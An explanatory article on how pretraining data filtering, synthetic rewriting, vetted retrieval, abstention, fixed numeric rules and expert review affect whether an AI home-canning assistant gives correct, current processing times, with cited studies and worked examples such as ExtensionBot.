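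Removing more duplicates does not always improve a model much. When Penedo and colleagues removed duplicates across all the snapshots, they lost up to 90 percent of the oldest ones and barely improved the model. In a snapshot from 2013, the tenth that survived was worse than the text they had removed, with more advertisements and lists of keywords. Good pages probably stay online longer, so more of them reappear in later snapshots and count as duplicates. The researchers chose instead to remove duplicates only within each snapshot, so old versions of revised pages remain in the corpus.

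Removing duplicates only partly solves the problem of shared errors. If sixty pages copy an outdated time word for word, a deduplication program reduces them to one, but it keeps all sixty if each blogger has retold the recipe in different words. The program may even remove more copies of the tested time than of the outdated one, because extension services often reproduce the same official table exactly.

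### Rules about layout

To find useful rules, Penedo and colleagues measured over 50 properties of a better and a worse set of pages and looked for differences. They adopted three new rules, which remove a page if:

- no more than 12 percent of its lines end in punctuation;
- at least 10 percent of its characters are in repeated lines; or
- at least 67 percent of its lines are shorter than 30 characters.

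Together the rules removed about 22 percent of the tokens and raised the average benchmark score by about 1 percent.

Such rules could remove canning tables. A line such as "Pints 20 minutes" is short and has no full stop, so a page that is mostly an official table could break two of the three rules. A blog post that gives an untested time within a long personal story would pass. Before training, a developer should run the tested guidance through the rules and exempt any pages they remove.

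### Scoring pages with a classifier

Since 2024, many developers have added a quality filter trained on examples. For the FineWeb-Edu dataset, Penedo and colleagues had Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a model from Meta, score 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They trained a much smaller classifier to predict those scores, ran it on all of FineWeb and kept the pages that scored at least 3.

They then trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on equal amounts of text from each corpus. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, FineWeb-Edu raised the score from 33 to 37 percent. This gain is larger than it seems, because guessing gives about 25 percent. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the score rose from 46 to 57 percent.

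DCLM's classifier is simpler and relies on single words and pairs of neighbouring words. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) explains that the classifier's "good" examples come from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of machine-written instructions and answers, and from popular answers on the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five. The "bad" examples are random web pages. The classifier scores each new page by how closely it resembles the good examples, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring pages.

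With this filter, Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model that scored 64 percent on MMLU. It beat the best previous model trained on open data by 6.6 percentage points and needed 40 percent less computation. In one set of experiments, scores ranged from 35 to 44 percent depending on the filter. People's judgements of page quality were of little use in choosing training text.

These filters are still in use. The training data for *EngGPT2* (2026), for example, includes FineWeb-Edu. But *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that filtering seems to stop mattering when a developer has enough computing power, at least in ordinary pretraining without later stages, though it should still help when computing power is limited. The paper adds that models trained on the unfiltered pool may learn inaccuracies in rare cases, and an outdated time for an unusual vegetable could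 easily be one of them.

### Style and truth

For FineWeb-Edu, Llama followed instructions to award up to five points for relevance to school subjects, coherence, clear writing and suitability for young pupils. None of the points depends on accuracy, which is typical of the field. *Assessing the Role of Data Quality in Training Bilingual Language Models* (Seto, ter Hoeve and colleagues, 2025) lists what earlier papers meant by "quality": fluent language, long texts, and informative writing in the style of a textbook.

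A page's style can therefore determine its score. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) shows that rewriting a page in Wikipedia's style can raise its educational score enough to get it into the corpus. According to *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025), DCLM's classifier may have learned to score news articles lower because they are not written as questions and answers. A university's outdated canning guide would probably score higher than a correct but clumsily written forum reply.

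The filters still improve models, because much of the web is spam or gibberish. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) finds that the filters work by discarding the worst pages, and that the pages they keep don't particularly resemble the good examples. An outdated recipe is neither spam nor gibberish, so the filters can leave it in the training data.

*GAPERON* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025) made an obvious improvement by asking about accuracy. It used a later Llama model to label 500,000 English and French pages as low, medium or high quality, with factual reliability as one of six criteria. But Llama could judge reliability only from the page and what it had learned in training. If its training text mostly gave the outdated time, it would tend to approve pages that gave the same time. The small classifier trained to imitate Llama's labels used at most 512 tokens of each page,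 so a processing time near the end of a long recipe could not affect the score.

### Benchmark questions in the corpus

Higher benchmark scores may also exaggerate how much a filter has helped. Godey and colleagues hid 35 questions and their answers from three benchmarks among 99,965 ordinary web pages, then used four classifiers to rank the whole set. DCLM's classifier put every question from MMLU and from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, in the top 5 percent. FineWeb-Edu's also ranked them high, while the researchers' own classifier showed no strong preference.

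If a developer keeps only the top 5 percent of web pages, benchmark questions that leaked onto those pages become about 20 times as common in the corpus, which can inflate the model's score. Godey and colleagues found the exact text of 24 percent of MMLU's questions in the training data of OLMo 2, which DCLM's classifier had filtered, compared with 1 percent for the original OLMo. Some of these matches don't show that a benchmark leaked, because a question such as "Which of the following statements is true?" could come from anywhere. The two corpora may also have differed in ways other than filtering.

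The preference need not be deliberate, because exam questions with short worked answers look like the material that both filters were built to find. Some corpora exclude such text. According to *EngGPT2*, the makers of FineMath, a collection of mathematical web pages, removed samples that shared long runs of words with four common tests.

Godey and colleagues trained their own models on text chosen for good writing. The models scored poorly on benchmarks but tended to beat their competitors when another language model judged how well they continued ordinary texts. A filter can evidently improve a model's writing without improving its benchmark scores, and neither test measures whether a model gives safe canning times.

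### A filter for truth

Suppose a developer uses a filter to remove false pages from a set of 1,000,000, of which 5 percent are false. The filter catches 80 percent of the false pages and wrongly drops 10 percent of the sound ones.

| | False pages | Sound pages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 50,000 | 950,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Removed | 40,000 | 95,000 | 135,000 |
| Left | 10,000 | 855,000 | 865,000 |

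The share of false pages falls from 5 percent to 1.2 percent, but 70 percent of the discarded pages were sound, because sound pages far outnumbered false ones. Losing one of a thousand pages about strawberry jam does no harm. But if 1,000 rare facts each appear on only one sound page, the corpus will lose about 100 of them. The model may then make up an answer when it could have learned the right one.

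The average catch rate also does not show whether a filter catches shared errors as well as scattered ones. The earlier corpus had 60 pages with an outdated canning time and 40 with the tested one. If the filter works as well on these as on other pages, it leaves 12 outdated pages and 36 tested ones, and the tested time becomes the most likely answer. A filter that judges pages by their agreement with other pages might instead miss all 60 outdated ones. If it also dropped four tested pages, the outdated time's share would rise from 60 to 62.5 percent.

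A developer could avoid this by comparing each page with the official table, but it would be simpler to give the model the table directly.

### Choosing the mix of subjects

Quality filters also change the mix of topics in a corpus. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) used a tool called WebOrganizer to sort a corpus of 200 billion tokens into 24 topics and 24 formats. With each of the two well-known filters, they then kept the 30 billion tokens that scored highest. The table gives each topic's share of the text, in percent.

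| Topic | Before filtering | After FineWeb-Edu's filter | After DCLM's filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food and dining | 3.6 | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| Home and hobbies | 5.9 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| Health | 6.5 | 14.3 | 7.6 |
| Science and technology | 4.1 | 15.8 | 8.4 |

Each filter kept 15 percent of the corpus overall, but FineWeb-Edu's kept about 6 percent of the food text and DCLM's about 9 percent, calculated from the shares in the table. This may not be a problem for a canning assistant, since the food category probably includes many restaurant listings and very little laboratory work. The figures do not show which food pages were kept, so a developer would have to inspect them.

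Much of FineWeb-Edu's advantage came from this shift in subject matter. When Wettig and colleagues picked pages at random but matched the filter's mix of topics and formats, they recovered 84 percent of its average gain on nine benchmarks. The figure was 35 percent for DCLM's filter, which therefore depends more on choosing particular pages within each category.

A developer can also set the proportions deliberately. Wettig and colleagues trained 512 very small models on different mixtures and used the results to predict the best mixture for a given test. Home and hobbies made up 1.1 percent of the predicted best mixture for MMLU, compared with 16.5 percent for HellaSwag, a test of common sense about everyday situations. A mixture chosen for both tests raised the average score from 51.6 to 54.6 percent. Using FineWeb-Edu's filter alone gave an average of 54.2 percent, and combining it with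 the mixture raised this to 56.2 percent.

No single corpus is therefore best for every purpose, and one tuned for academic exams may well be a poor basis for a cooking assistant. A developer could use canning questions as the target. Models this small would answer hardly any of them correctly, but the method needs only the probability that each model assigns to the right answer. Wettig and colleagues point out that their categories do not capture factual errors, so adding more food text from the same web data would still add its mistakes.

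### Labelling text by source

In metadata conditioning, a developer keeps doubtful pages but labels every page with its source, so the model can learn which labels go with which kind of text. Wettig and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Gao and others in which this method improved performance. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment with invented biographies, marking the useful text prevented much of the damage from junk.

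The method keeps rare facts that a filter might discard. For canning, the label should include the date as well as the website, because an extension service's outdated bulletin is on the same website as its current ones. A label does not guarantee that the model will prefer the tested processing time when a user asks a question without naming a source, so the developer would have to test that with canning questions.

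### Rewriting web text

The biggest recent change is that developers now have models rewrite web pages before training on them. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) compared many ways of doing this, generating more than a trillion tokens. They trained models with 1.2 billion parameters on equal parts rewritten and original text and averaged the scores on 12 benchmarks.

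The instructions for rewriting mattered most. Turning pages into mathematical problems gave an average score of 15.3, compared with 14.8 for tables, 14.5 for lists of frequently asked questions and 14.3 for tutorials. Summaries scored 13.0, below the 13.8 for DCLM's unrewritten corpus. Two of the six groups of benchmarks test mathematics and table reading, which may explain some of the advantage of those formats. A rewriting model with one billion parameters did slightly better than one with 27 billion, so the method needs little computing power.

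Benchmark averages don't reliably show whether a small model copies "25 minutes" correctly, so anyone rewriting canning pages should compare the numbers in the original and the rewrite. Even a perfect rewrite preserves the original's errors. If a rambling blog post with an outdated recipe is rewritten as a neat tutorial, the recipe is still outdated, but a quality filter is more likely to accept it. If the rewriting model also adds advice from its own training, the corpus acquires some of the problems of model collapse.

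### Adding specialist text

A developer can continue pretraining a finished model on text from one subject. Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) did this for German medicine in *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap*. They used a model to label about 260,000 German web pages as medical or not, trained a small classifier on the labels, and used the classifier to pick 7.3 million medical pages out of 428 million. The classifier was correct for 95 percent of the pages it selected, but it missed a fifth of the medical ones.

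They trained three models on this text, then blended each model's parameters with those of its original version to restore its ability to follow instructions. The table gives the average score, in percent, on four German medical tests.

| Model | Original | After medical training | After blending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 49.7 | 56.3 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59.1 | 64.9 | 65.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 71.9 | 73.5 | 74.9 |

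The small models gained about 6 points. The large model gained 1.6 points before blending, which is about the margin of error. In head-to-head comparisons with the original 24-billion-parameter model, the adapted Qwen model won about 3.5 times as often as before the training. The process also introduced faults. The adapted models sometimes mixed languages and gave longer answers.

The classifier selected pages about medicine without checking whether they were correct, so it also collected the mistakes on those pages. The same method applied to canning would collect food blogs along with pages from extension services. A developer would do better to start from a short list of trusted publishers, though that leaves much less text to train on.

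### Restating facts in several forms

A model needs some repetition to learn a small specialist collection, and the form of the repetition matters. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, took 36 recent computer science papers, court opinions and medical case reports that were not in their models' training data. They had a language model restate each one as a blog post, a textbook chapter, and a set of questions and answers, then compared these versions with plain paraphrases of the same total length.

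The table gives results for a model with 7 billion parameters. The last column measures how well the model predicts exact phrases from the originals, and numbers closer to zero are better.

| Additional training text | Stated facts (multiple choice) | Inferences (multiple choice) | Exact phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3% | 41.3% | −16.3 |
| Originals | 37.2% | 42.1% | −10.0 |
| Originals and paraphrases | 37.5% | 41.7% | −10.3 |
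| Originals, paraphrases and restatements | 40.3% | 49.2% | −9.6 |
| Restatements only | 42.3% | 50.9% | −12.0 |

The restatements helped most with questions that required combining facts, but without the originals the model became worse at exact phrases. For canning, a developer should therefore probably keep the official page in the training data and add restatements, such as an explanation of why quarts need longer than pints. Larger models benefited more, and a model with a billion parameters gained little. Restatements written by a stronger model were no more effective than those written by a weaker one.

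### Building text from extracted facts

When a model rewrites a whole page, it tends to keep the main points and drop the details. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AFCS*, examined 200 facts lost this way. The lost facts were often single table rows, minor names, or exact dates reduced to a year, and a canning table consists almost entirely of such details.

Wang and colleagues therefore reversed the order. Their program first extracts atomic facts from a page, with separate instructions for tables, lists, numbers and prose. It checks each fact against the passage it came from, then writes summaries, paraphrases, continuations and questions that must include the fact. It extracted 313 million facts from about 6.7 million Wikipedia articles. For articles with at least 100 facts, the resulting text covered 82.5 percent of the facts. WRAP and Nemotron-CC, two established methods that rewrite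 passages, covered 61.2 and 66.5 percent.

The researchers continued pretraining two models on 20 billion tokens from each method. They tested the models on SimpleQA and on PopQA, which includes many questions about little-known subjects. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Additional training text | SimpleQA, 7B model | PopQA, 7B model | SimpleQA, 32B model | PopQA, 32B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
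| None | 3.6 | 23.1 | 5.9 | 29.2 |
| WRAP | 4.0 | 25.7 | 7.1 | 32.5 |
| Nemotron-CC | 4.0 | 26.4 | 6.8 | 33.0 |
| AFCS | 5.6 | 29.8 | 9.1 | 37.2 |

AFCS did best on every test, but even the larger model got more than 90 percent of the SimpleQA questions wrong. Training is an unreliable way to teach a model isolated facts, and an assistant that retrieves the official table doesn't depend on training for the facts in it.

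The extraction also made mistakes. In a check of 500 articles, 5.9 percent of the extracted facts were wrong. That may be tolerable for general knowledge, but a developer should check every extracted canning time by hand, which is feasible because the official tables are short. The program checks a fact only against its source, so a time from an outdated handbook will pass, and the program will then restate it in several forms.

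### Text that crawlers cannot collect

All these methods depend on having the right text, and publishers can withhold it. A website can ask crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, to stay away by listing them in a file called robots.txt. Compliance is voluntary, so some sites also block crawlers at the server or put their text behind a login. Open corpora rely heavily on Common Crawl, so a site that blocks its crawler will be missing from future versions of many of them. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic run their own crawlers, which a site can block separately.

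The effect on a specialist subject depends on which sites block crawlers. Publishers who pay to test recipes and earn their income from website visitors have good reason to block them, especially if AI summaries are taking their traffic. Someone who publishes thousands of untested machine-written recipes has less to protect. If half of the 40 pages with the tested canning time blocked crawlers and none of the 60 outdated pages did, the outdated time would appear on 75 percent of the pages still available to crawlers, up from 60 percent, without anyone writing a new false page.

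Blocking can also leave a corpus out of date. FineWeb includes snapshots from as far back as 2013, and a site's old pages stay in those snapshots even if the site blocks crawlers today. If the site later corrects a processing time, the corpus will contain only the old one.

Excluding data for legal reasons leaves similar gaps. Godey and colleagues excluded a well-known collection of books because of copyright concerns, and their early models scored lower than others on Lambada, a test built from that collection. They suspect that some competing models were trained on the books, which would give those models an unfair advantage.

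A developer who needs a blocked source can ask for permission or pay for a licence. This should rarely be necessary for canning, because the main tested tables come from public bodies that want people to use them.

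## Supplying vetted sources and checking answers

Few developers can retrain a commercial model, but any developer can control which documents it receives with a question and check its answer before a user reads it. This approach suits canning well because the tested processing times fit into a few short tables. A developer would normally build a vetted collection for retrieval, decide when the assistant should decline to answer, add fixed rules for the numbers that are most dangerous to get wrong, and have experts review the answers before and after release.

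### Choosing and dating the documents

*Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zahweh, Hasan and Chehab, 2026) describes a typical retrieval system. A program cuts each document into passages of up to 1,000 characters and converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It converts the user's question in the same way and finds the 20 passages with the most similar embeddings. It then reorders these by relevance and gives the top five to the language model.

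None of these steps depends on whether a passage is true, so somebody has to check the documents first. A canning collection could consist of the National Center's tables and a few dozen extension pages, which a food preservation specialist could read in full. Somebody also has to stay responsible for the collection. In *Retrieval-grounded multilingual LLM assistance for island smallholder farmers*, a local organisation keeps editorial control of the assistant's content.

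Cutting up a document can separate a processing time from its heading. A safer method is to turn every table entry into a complete sentence, such as "Process pints of green beans for 20 minutes at 15 pounds in a weighted-gauge canner between 1,001 and 2,000 feet." A simple program can do this, so there is no risk of a language model changing the numbers.

Each passage also needs a date and a note of what it replaces, because a passage's similarity to the question doesn't show whether it is current. *Self-Aware Vector Embeddings for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gives the example of a policy limit that changes from 30 days to 60. A question about the limit matches both versions almost equally well. The paper reports that *VersionRAG* (2025), a system that tracks how documents change, answered 90 percent of questions correctly in a test of this problem, compared with 58 percent for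 ordinary retrieval.

Deleting every old version of a source can remove facts that an assistant needs. *NuggetIndex* (2026) describes a system that stores single facts with the dates they were valid. In one of its tests, a simpler system that searched only the latest snapshot gave almost no contradictory answers, but it also retrieved none of the facts it needed. The test used facts that change over time, so many of the answers were probably in older versions. Home canners nearly always need the current processing time, but a clearly labelled copy of the old one would help an assistant explain to the owner of a 1988 handbook why its figure is too short.

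Some new pages add to an old one without replacing it. The National Center for Home Food Preservation's *Home Canning Safety* includes a September 2026 statement on steam canners, which heat jars of high-acid food in steam instead of boiling water. The statement links to existing guidelines and adds two steps: measuring the steam's temperature at the vent before starting the timer, and leaving the jars in the closed canner for 5 minutes at the end. The two documents don't contradict each other, so software that looks for contradictions would not connect them. Unless an editor combines them, the assistant may retrieve the guidelines without the extra steps.

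### Conflicts between documents

Zahweh and colleagues built a check that runs whenever someone adds a document. A language model compares each new passage with similar ones already in the collection, and if two disagree, a person decides which to keep. To test the check, the researchers assembled 100 documents and made a second version of each, with false answers in two of its five passages. The check reduced the share of affected questions for which a false passage reached the answering model from 85 to 18 percent. The share of answers containing the false value fell from 3.5 to 0.5 percent.

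The simulated editor in this test always kept the correct version, but a human editor would sometimes keep the wrong one. The conflicts the check missed were typically between passages that were identical except for one name or number. The model detected the difference but classified it as unimportant. A revised processing time for canning is this kind of change, so a developer should have an ordinary program compare the numbers in nearly identical passages.

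Even without the check, few answers repeated the false value, perhaps because many of these values were implausible. Zahweh and colleagues cite earlier research in which slightly altered numbers misled models far more often than absurd ones. A subtle error, such as 25 minutes instead of 40, might therefore mislead models more often than their test suggests.

Some conflicts will still reach the answering model. *ConflictRAG* (2026) handles them according to their cause. If the documents come from different periods, the system prioritises the latest, and if they express opinions, it presents each view with its source. For factual contradictions, it scores each document on qualities such as authority, recency and consistency. The paper acknowledges that the consistency score may favour an error that most of the documents share.

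The developer of a canning assistant can avoid such scoring by ranking the sources in advance, with the National Center's current tables at the top. If two current official pages disagree, the assistant should tell the user. *NuggetIndex* takes this approach by marking disputed facts as "contested" so the model can qualify its answer.

### How much retrieval helps

Suppose the search finds the right page for 90 percent of questions, and the model reads it correctly 97 percent of the time. For the other 10 percent, the model answers from memory and is right 80 percent of the time. Its overall accuracy is 0.90 × 0.97 + 0.10 × 0.80 = 95.3 percent. Of the 4.7 percentage points lost, 2.7 come from misreading the right page and 2.0 from failed searches.

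| Improvement | New accuracy | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the misreadings (97% to 98.5% read correctly) | 96.65% | 1.35 |
| Halve the failed searches (90% to 95% found) | 96.15% | 0.85 |

Improving reading accuracy helps more here than improving search, because the model answers most questions correctly from memory when a search fails. Raising reading accuracy by one percentage point adds 0.9 points to overall accuracy, while raising the search success rate by one point adds only 0.17.

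The model's memory is probably much worse for rarely canned foods. If it were right only 40 percent of the time, failed searches would lower accuracy by 6 percentage points. Halving those failures would raise accuracy by 2.85 points, compared with 1.35 points for halving the misreadings. The two gains are equal when memory is right 70 percent of the time. A developer should therefore do this calculation separately for commonly and rarely canned foods.

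Small design choices can change how well the search works. In Zahweh and colleagues' test, the passage with the answer was among the first five results for 89 percent of questions. Reordering the passages with a small ranking model lowered this to 77 percent, while using a language model raised it to 96 percent. The two reordering methods had performed equally well on a standard search test, so a developer has to compare them on canning questions.

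The calculation assumes that the "right page" is correct. If the page gives an outdated time, a system that searches and reads perfectly will still give that time to every user who asks. The answer will have a citation, so the error will be harder to notice than an unsupported guess.

### The case of ExtensionBot

ExtensionBot, an assistant of this kind, is already in public use. The Extension Foundation, a nonprofit in the US extension system, has been developing it since 2019. It handled more than 60,000 conversations between May 2024 and April 2025, according to the foundation's *ExtensionBot*. The foundation's *Extension AI* explains that the bot answers only from curated content, mostly from extension services, and cites its sources.

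A management system displays when a program last collected each dataset and when ExtensionBot last ingested it. These dates show how recent the copy is, but a 1988 bulletin collected yesterday would have yesterday's date, so the system also needs the date of the advice.

An earlier list from the Extension Foundation shows how broadly the term "curated" can be applied. Of roughly 367,700 items, 313,443 came from Ask Extension, a service that answers questions from the public. Old replies to individuals are probably harder to maintain than tables, since few reasons exist for anyone to correct an old reply when a processing time changes.

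A university that installs ExtensionBot can set it to favour local material and use other content when it finds nothing relevant there. Local canning material would help users in mountain states, but the other content might give them instructions written for lower altitudes.

In March 2026, GROW, a network of US weed scientists, published *Battle of the Bots*, which compared ExtensionBot with three general chatbots. Four extension scientists asked 24 questions and rated the answers from poor to excellent. ChatGPT scored 60 percent, ExtensionBot 54 percent, and DeepSeek and Google Gemini between 51 and 56 percent, but these differences mean little with so few questions.

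The questions about herbicide labels are more informative because labels, like canning tables, contain exact instructions and have many outdated versions on the web. ExtensionBot answered 43 percent of these questions correctly, while the others scored 19 to 33 percent. The vetted collection seems to have helped, but 43 percent is far too low to rely on. ExtensionBot was also the only one that consistently linked to its sources, so users could check its answers.

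AI AgriBench, a larger test of farming knowledge, showed less benefit. Agronomists reviewed its 416 questions, according to the Center for Digital Agriculture's *Building Trust in AI Agronomy Through Transparent Benchmarking* (2026). ExtensionBot, which uses retrieval, came sixth of 27 systems. But AI AgriBench's *AI-AgriBench* reports that adding retrieval did not significantly improve accuracy over the same models without it.

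That result is weaker evidence against retrieval than it looks, because more than half of the systems scored above 90 percent for accuracy and had little room to improve. In the worked example, a model that was right 95 percent of the time from memory would gain less than 2 percentage points from retrieval. The test also excluded region-specific references and decisions that depend on a particular farm, where local documents should help most.

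The Extension Foundation's *Independent evaluation* presents these results more favourably. It reports ExtensionBot's score of 80 percent on herbicide resistance in the GROW test but omits its overall score of 54 percent. The Foundation is also a founding member of the group that runs AI AgriBench. The page describes a third study, in which ExtensionBot correctly answered a question about how many cattle a pasture could support in one county. It abstained for the other county because it had no data. Abstaining was right, but one question is very little evidence. None of these evaluations covered canning.

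### Searching the open web

If a developer finds a vetted collection too small and lets the assistant search the whole web, the assistant is again exposed to unreliable sources, as Google's was when it suggested putting glue on pizza.

It can even make wrong answers more common. Suppose a search returns five random pages from the earlier set, in which 60 pages give an outdated time and 40 give the tested one. The outdated pages will outnumber the others about 69 percent of the time, so a model that follows the majority will be wrong more often than one that samples from memory in the original 60/40 proportions. In Schuster and colleagues' experiments, repetition could outweigh a credible source, which suggests that some models would follow the majority.

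Restricting the search to trusted sites removes the blogs but not the old bulletins on those sites. When an assistant takes a wrong time from an old bulletin, the error can usually be traced through the citation, but someone has to open the cited page and compare it with the current table to notice.

### Keeping facts outside the model

Ordinary retrieval doesn't remove what the model memorised in training, so an outdated time may still override the one in the document. Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *CO-LMLM*, tried to prevent this by keeping facts out of the model during pretraining.

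Small models marked the factual phrases in the training text. The training program then left those phrases out when calculating the penalty for bad predictions, so the model being trained was not rewarded for memorising them. It learned instead to produce a special marker wherever a fact belonged. When the marker appears, a program uses the model's internal activity to search an external store and inserts the closest entry into the text.

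The table gives scores for models with 360 million parameters, trained on the same 90 billion tokens of web text.

| Model | SimpleQA Verified | PopQA |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.3 | 18.9 |
| Trained with an external store | 21.7 | 50.6 |
| The same model with the store switched off | 0.5 | 17.3 |

The last row shows that most of the improvement came from the store. Feldman and colleagues point out that 21.7 is higher than the published score for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a far larger model, but the comparison favours their system because SimpleQA Verified tests what a model can recall without looking anything up.

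Most of the system's errors on PopQA came from retrieving the wrong fact, and it rarely misused a fact it had retrieved. It also failed to search when it should have, since forcing it to search before answering improved some scores by up to 9.3 points. These are small models, and the tests mainly covered the kind of facts found in Wikipedia.

An external store built from web text would still contain the 60 outdated canning times, but each entry is linked to its source document, so a developer could find and delete the outdated ones without retraining. However, the entries are as short as possible. One might contain only "25 minutes", and its jar size and altitude would affect only the numbers used to find it. For canning, ordinary retrieval of complete sentences is therefore easier to check.

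### Abstention and its cost

When a search fails, the assistant can decline to answer from memory. In the worked example, this would reduce wrong answers from 4.7 to 2.7 percent and correct answers from 95.3 to 87.3 percent, so the assistant would withhold four correct answers for every wrong one. That is worthwhile under the 9-point penalty described earlier for a confidence target of 0.9, but probably not for low-stakes questions, such as those about the texture of jam.

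The easiest method is to instruct the model to decline unless a retrieved passage gives the processing time for that food, jar size and altitude. The program also has to check that the passage does so, because a search nearly always returns something, and the closest passage to a question about canning lobster may be about crab.

Models also abstain more often when documents conflict. In Zahweh and colleagues' test, the model using one of the ranking methods declined to answer 32 percent of the affected questions when the collection was clean and 42.5 percent when it contained contradictory versions of documents. A sudden rise in abstentions may therefore mean that someone has added a bad document.

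Developers can also use rewards to train a model to abstain, as TruthRL did successfully in 2025. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the size of the reward for "I don't know" directly controls the trade-off between accuracy and made-up answers. The developer of a model for canning advice would choose a larger reward than the developer of a trivia game.

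More recent results are mixed. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, trained Qwen3-14B with several versions of this method and found no consistent improvement. They used only 504 questions, so a larger effort might have succeeded.

Their other approach worked better. They left the answering model unchanged and trained a separate selector on 8,000 of its answers, which a program had marked right or wrong. The selector estimates the chance that a new answer is right, and the system shows the answer only if the estimate exceeds the confidence target. They compared the selector with a simpler filter that asks the original model whether its answer is true. The figures below are averages across two confidence targets on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions.

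| Method | Questions answered | Answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the original model | 20.2% | 23.0% |
| Trained selector | 30.9% | 14.5% |

Out of 100 questions, the selector gave about 26 right answers instead of 16, with about the same number of wrong ones, but it still left 69 unanswered. On a second question set, NQ-Open, it beat the simple filter but scored worse than a system that never answers. The researchers had trained and calibrated the selector only on TriviaQA, so a developer should not expect one trained on general trivia to work for questions about canning.

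Declining to answer helps most with rare facts and untested foods, and least with shared errors. Users soon complain when an assistant declines too often, but a confident error may go unnoticed.

### Fixed rules for numbers that must not vary

When a value is too important to leave to a language model, a program can keep it in a table and check every answer against it. For example, a rule could block any answer that gives a final temperature below 165°F (74°C) for chicken. The rule should also add the temperature when an answer leaves it out, since most of the cookbook recipes in the NC State review did not include one.

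A temperature rule simplifies cooking, so it can make mistakes. It would reject a sound recipe for chicken held long enough at a lower temperature, which can also be safe because how many bacteria survive depends on time as well as temperature. The rule can also approve an answer that leads to undercooked meat, because a thermometer near the surface of a thick piece may show 165°F while the centre is still cooler. A table that lists only beef, pork and poultry can't be used to check a venison recipe until someone adds venison.

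To look up a canning time and pressure in the table, the assistant needs to know the food, how the user prepared it, the jar size, the altitude and the type of canner. If any of these is missing, the assistant should ask for it. If the table has no entry for the combination, the assistant should decline to answer. Otherwise, it should copy the time and pressure from the table and use the language model only to explain them.

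Preparation is the easiest of these to overlook. The National Center warns that thawed tomatoes collapse, which makes it easy to pack too many into a jar and underheat them, so it requires cooks to heat them before filling the jars. An answer that left out this step would pass a check that covered only "tomatoes", the jar size and the time. Similarly, a recipe for strawberry jam with jalapeños might pass a check for strawberry jam, although the peppers could make it unsafe.

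Confusing units also causes errors. Ohio State University's *Safe at home* states that only vinegar with 5 percent acidity is safe for canning. The National Center points out that 5 percent acidity is not the same as a pH of 5.0. A rule that only searched for a 5 near the word "vinegar" would accept both.

Fixed rules work well against shared errors and misread tables because they don't depend on what the model has learned. But they are still subject to "garbage in, garbage out" in its original sense. If someone types 20 instead of 25 into the table, every user who asks about quarts of green beans will get the same wrong time. Two people should enter the table separately and compare the results.

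### Expert review and practical trials

Before release, food preservation specialists should review both the rules and the assistant's answers to the test questions. They can catch problems that a rule doesn't cover, such as a correct time given for the wrong preparation. They could also write standard answers to the most common questions, so the model doesn't have to compose them.

One expert's approval is not enough. Mensah and Swortzel (2026), in *Generative AI and Extension Program Planning and Evaluation*, had two specialists mark ChatGPT's answers about planning and evaluating extension programmes. Their agreement on Cohen's kappa was only 0.38, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Experts should agree more often about canning, which has more definite answers than programme planning.

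Even if experts approve an answer, people may make mistakes when they follow it. In a practical trial, home canners would use the assistant with their own equipment while an observer recorded the jar size, pressure and time they used. The participants would then discard any jars processed incorrectly. The trial could show that people read "11 pounds" as the weight of the beans, or that they start the timer before the canner has reached pressure.

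It could also reveal faulty equipment. Oklahoma State University Extension offers to test dial gauges on pressure canners, because a user can follow a correct answer exactly and still underheat the food if the gauge is wrong. Improving the text would not fix that, but the assistant could remind users to have their gauges tested.

### Monitoring after release

Random checks find few errors when errors are rare. Suppose an assistant gives 60,000 answers a year, roughly ExtensionBot's number of conversations, and 0.5 percent are wrong. That makes 300 wrong answers, but an expert who read 600 answers at random would find only about three of them. The developer should therefore focus most reviews on dangerous topics, such as low-acid foods, and on answers without a source. A smaller random sample is still needed to estimate the overall error rate.

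User feedback is a poor substitute for checking answers. Oregon State University Extension's *ExtensionBot Demo* describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons on each response. These might help identify a confusing answer or baking advice that burns a cake. But home canners seldom find out that a processing time was too short, so they have little reason to press thumbs-down.

The developer should repeat the full test after every change to the model, the instructions or the documents. In the cattle study, researchers asked OpenAI's models the same question 1,000 times each. GPT-4 and GPT-4o gave nearly opposite answers, and accuracy ranged from 0.2 to 99.8 percent. These models are old, but the result shows how much an update can change a specialised answer. The Foundation can replace ExtensionBot's underlying model by design, so it should retest the system each time it does.

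A correct document can also become misleading when products change. The National Center reports that shops now sell more brands of lemon juice labelled "not from concentrate", so an old instruction to add "bottled lemon juice" is easier to misread. Approving a substitute acid takes months or years of laboratory work, so in the meantime the assistant has to decline to recommend one.

### Causes and cures

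| Cause of the wrong answer | Most useful cure | Sign that the cure has failed |
|---|---|---|
| Shared error in the training text | Vetted retrieval and fixed rules | The answer has the popular number and no source |
| Outdated page in the collection | Dates, version notes and removal | The answer matches its source but not the current table |
| Rare fact | Vetted retrieval, or abstention if the search fails | The answer changes between attempts |
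| Misread table | Complete sentences and fixed rules | The answer differs from the page it cites |
| False premise in the question | Instructions to correct it, tested by experts | The answer gives a boiling time for green beans |
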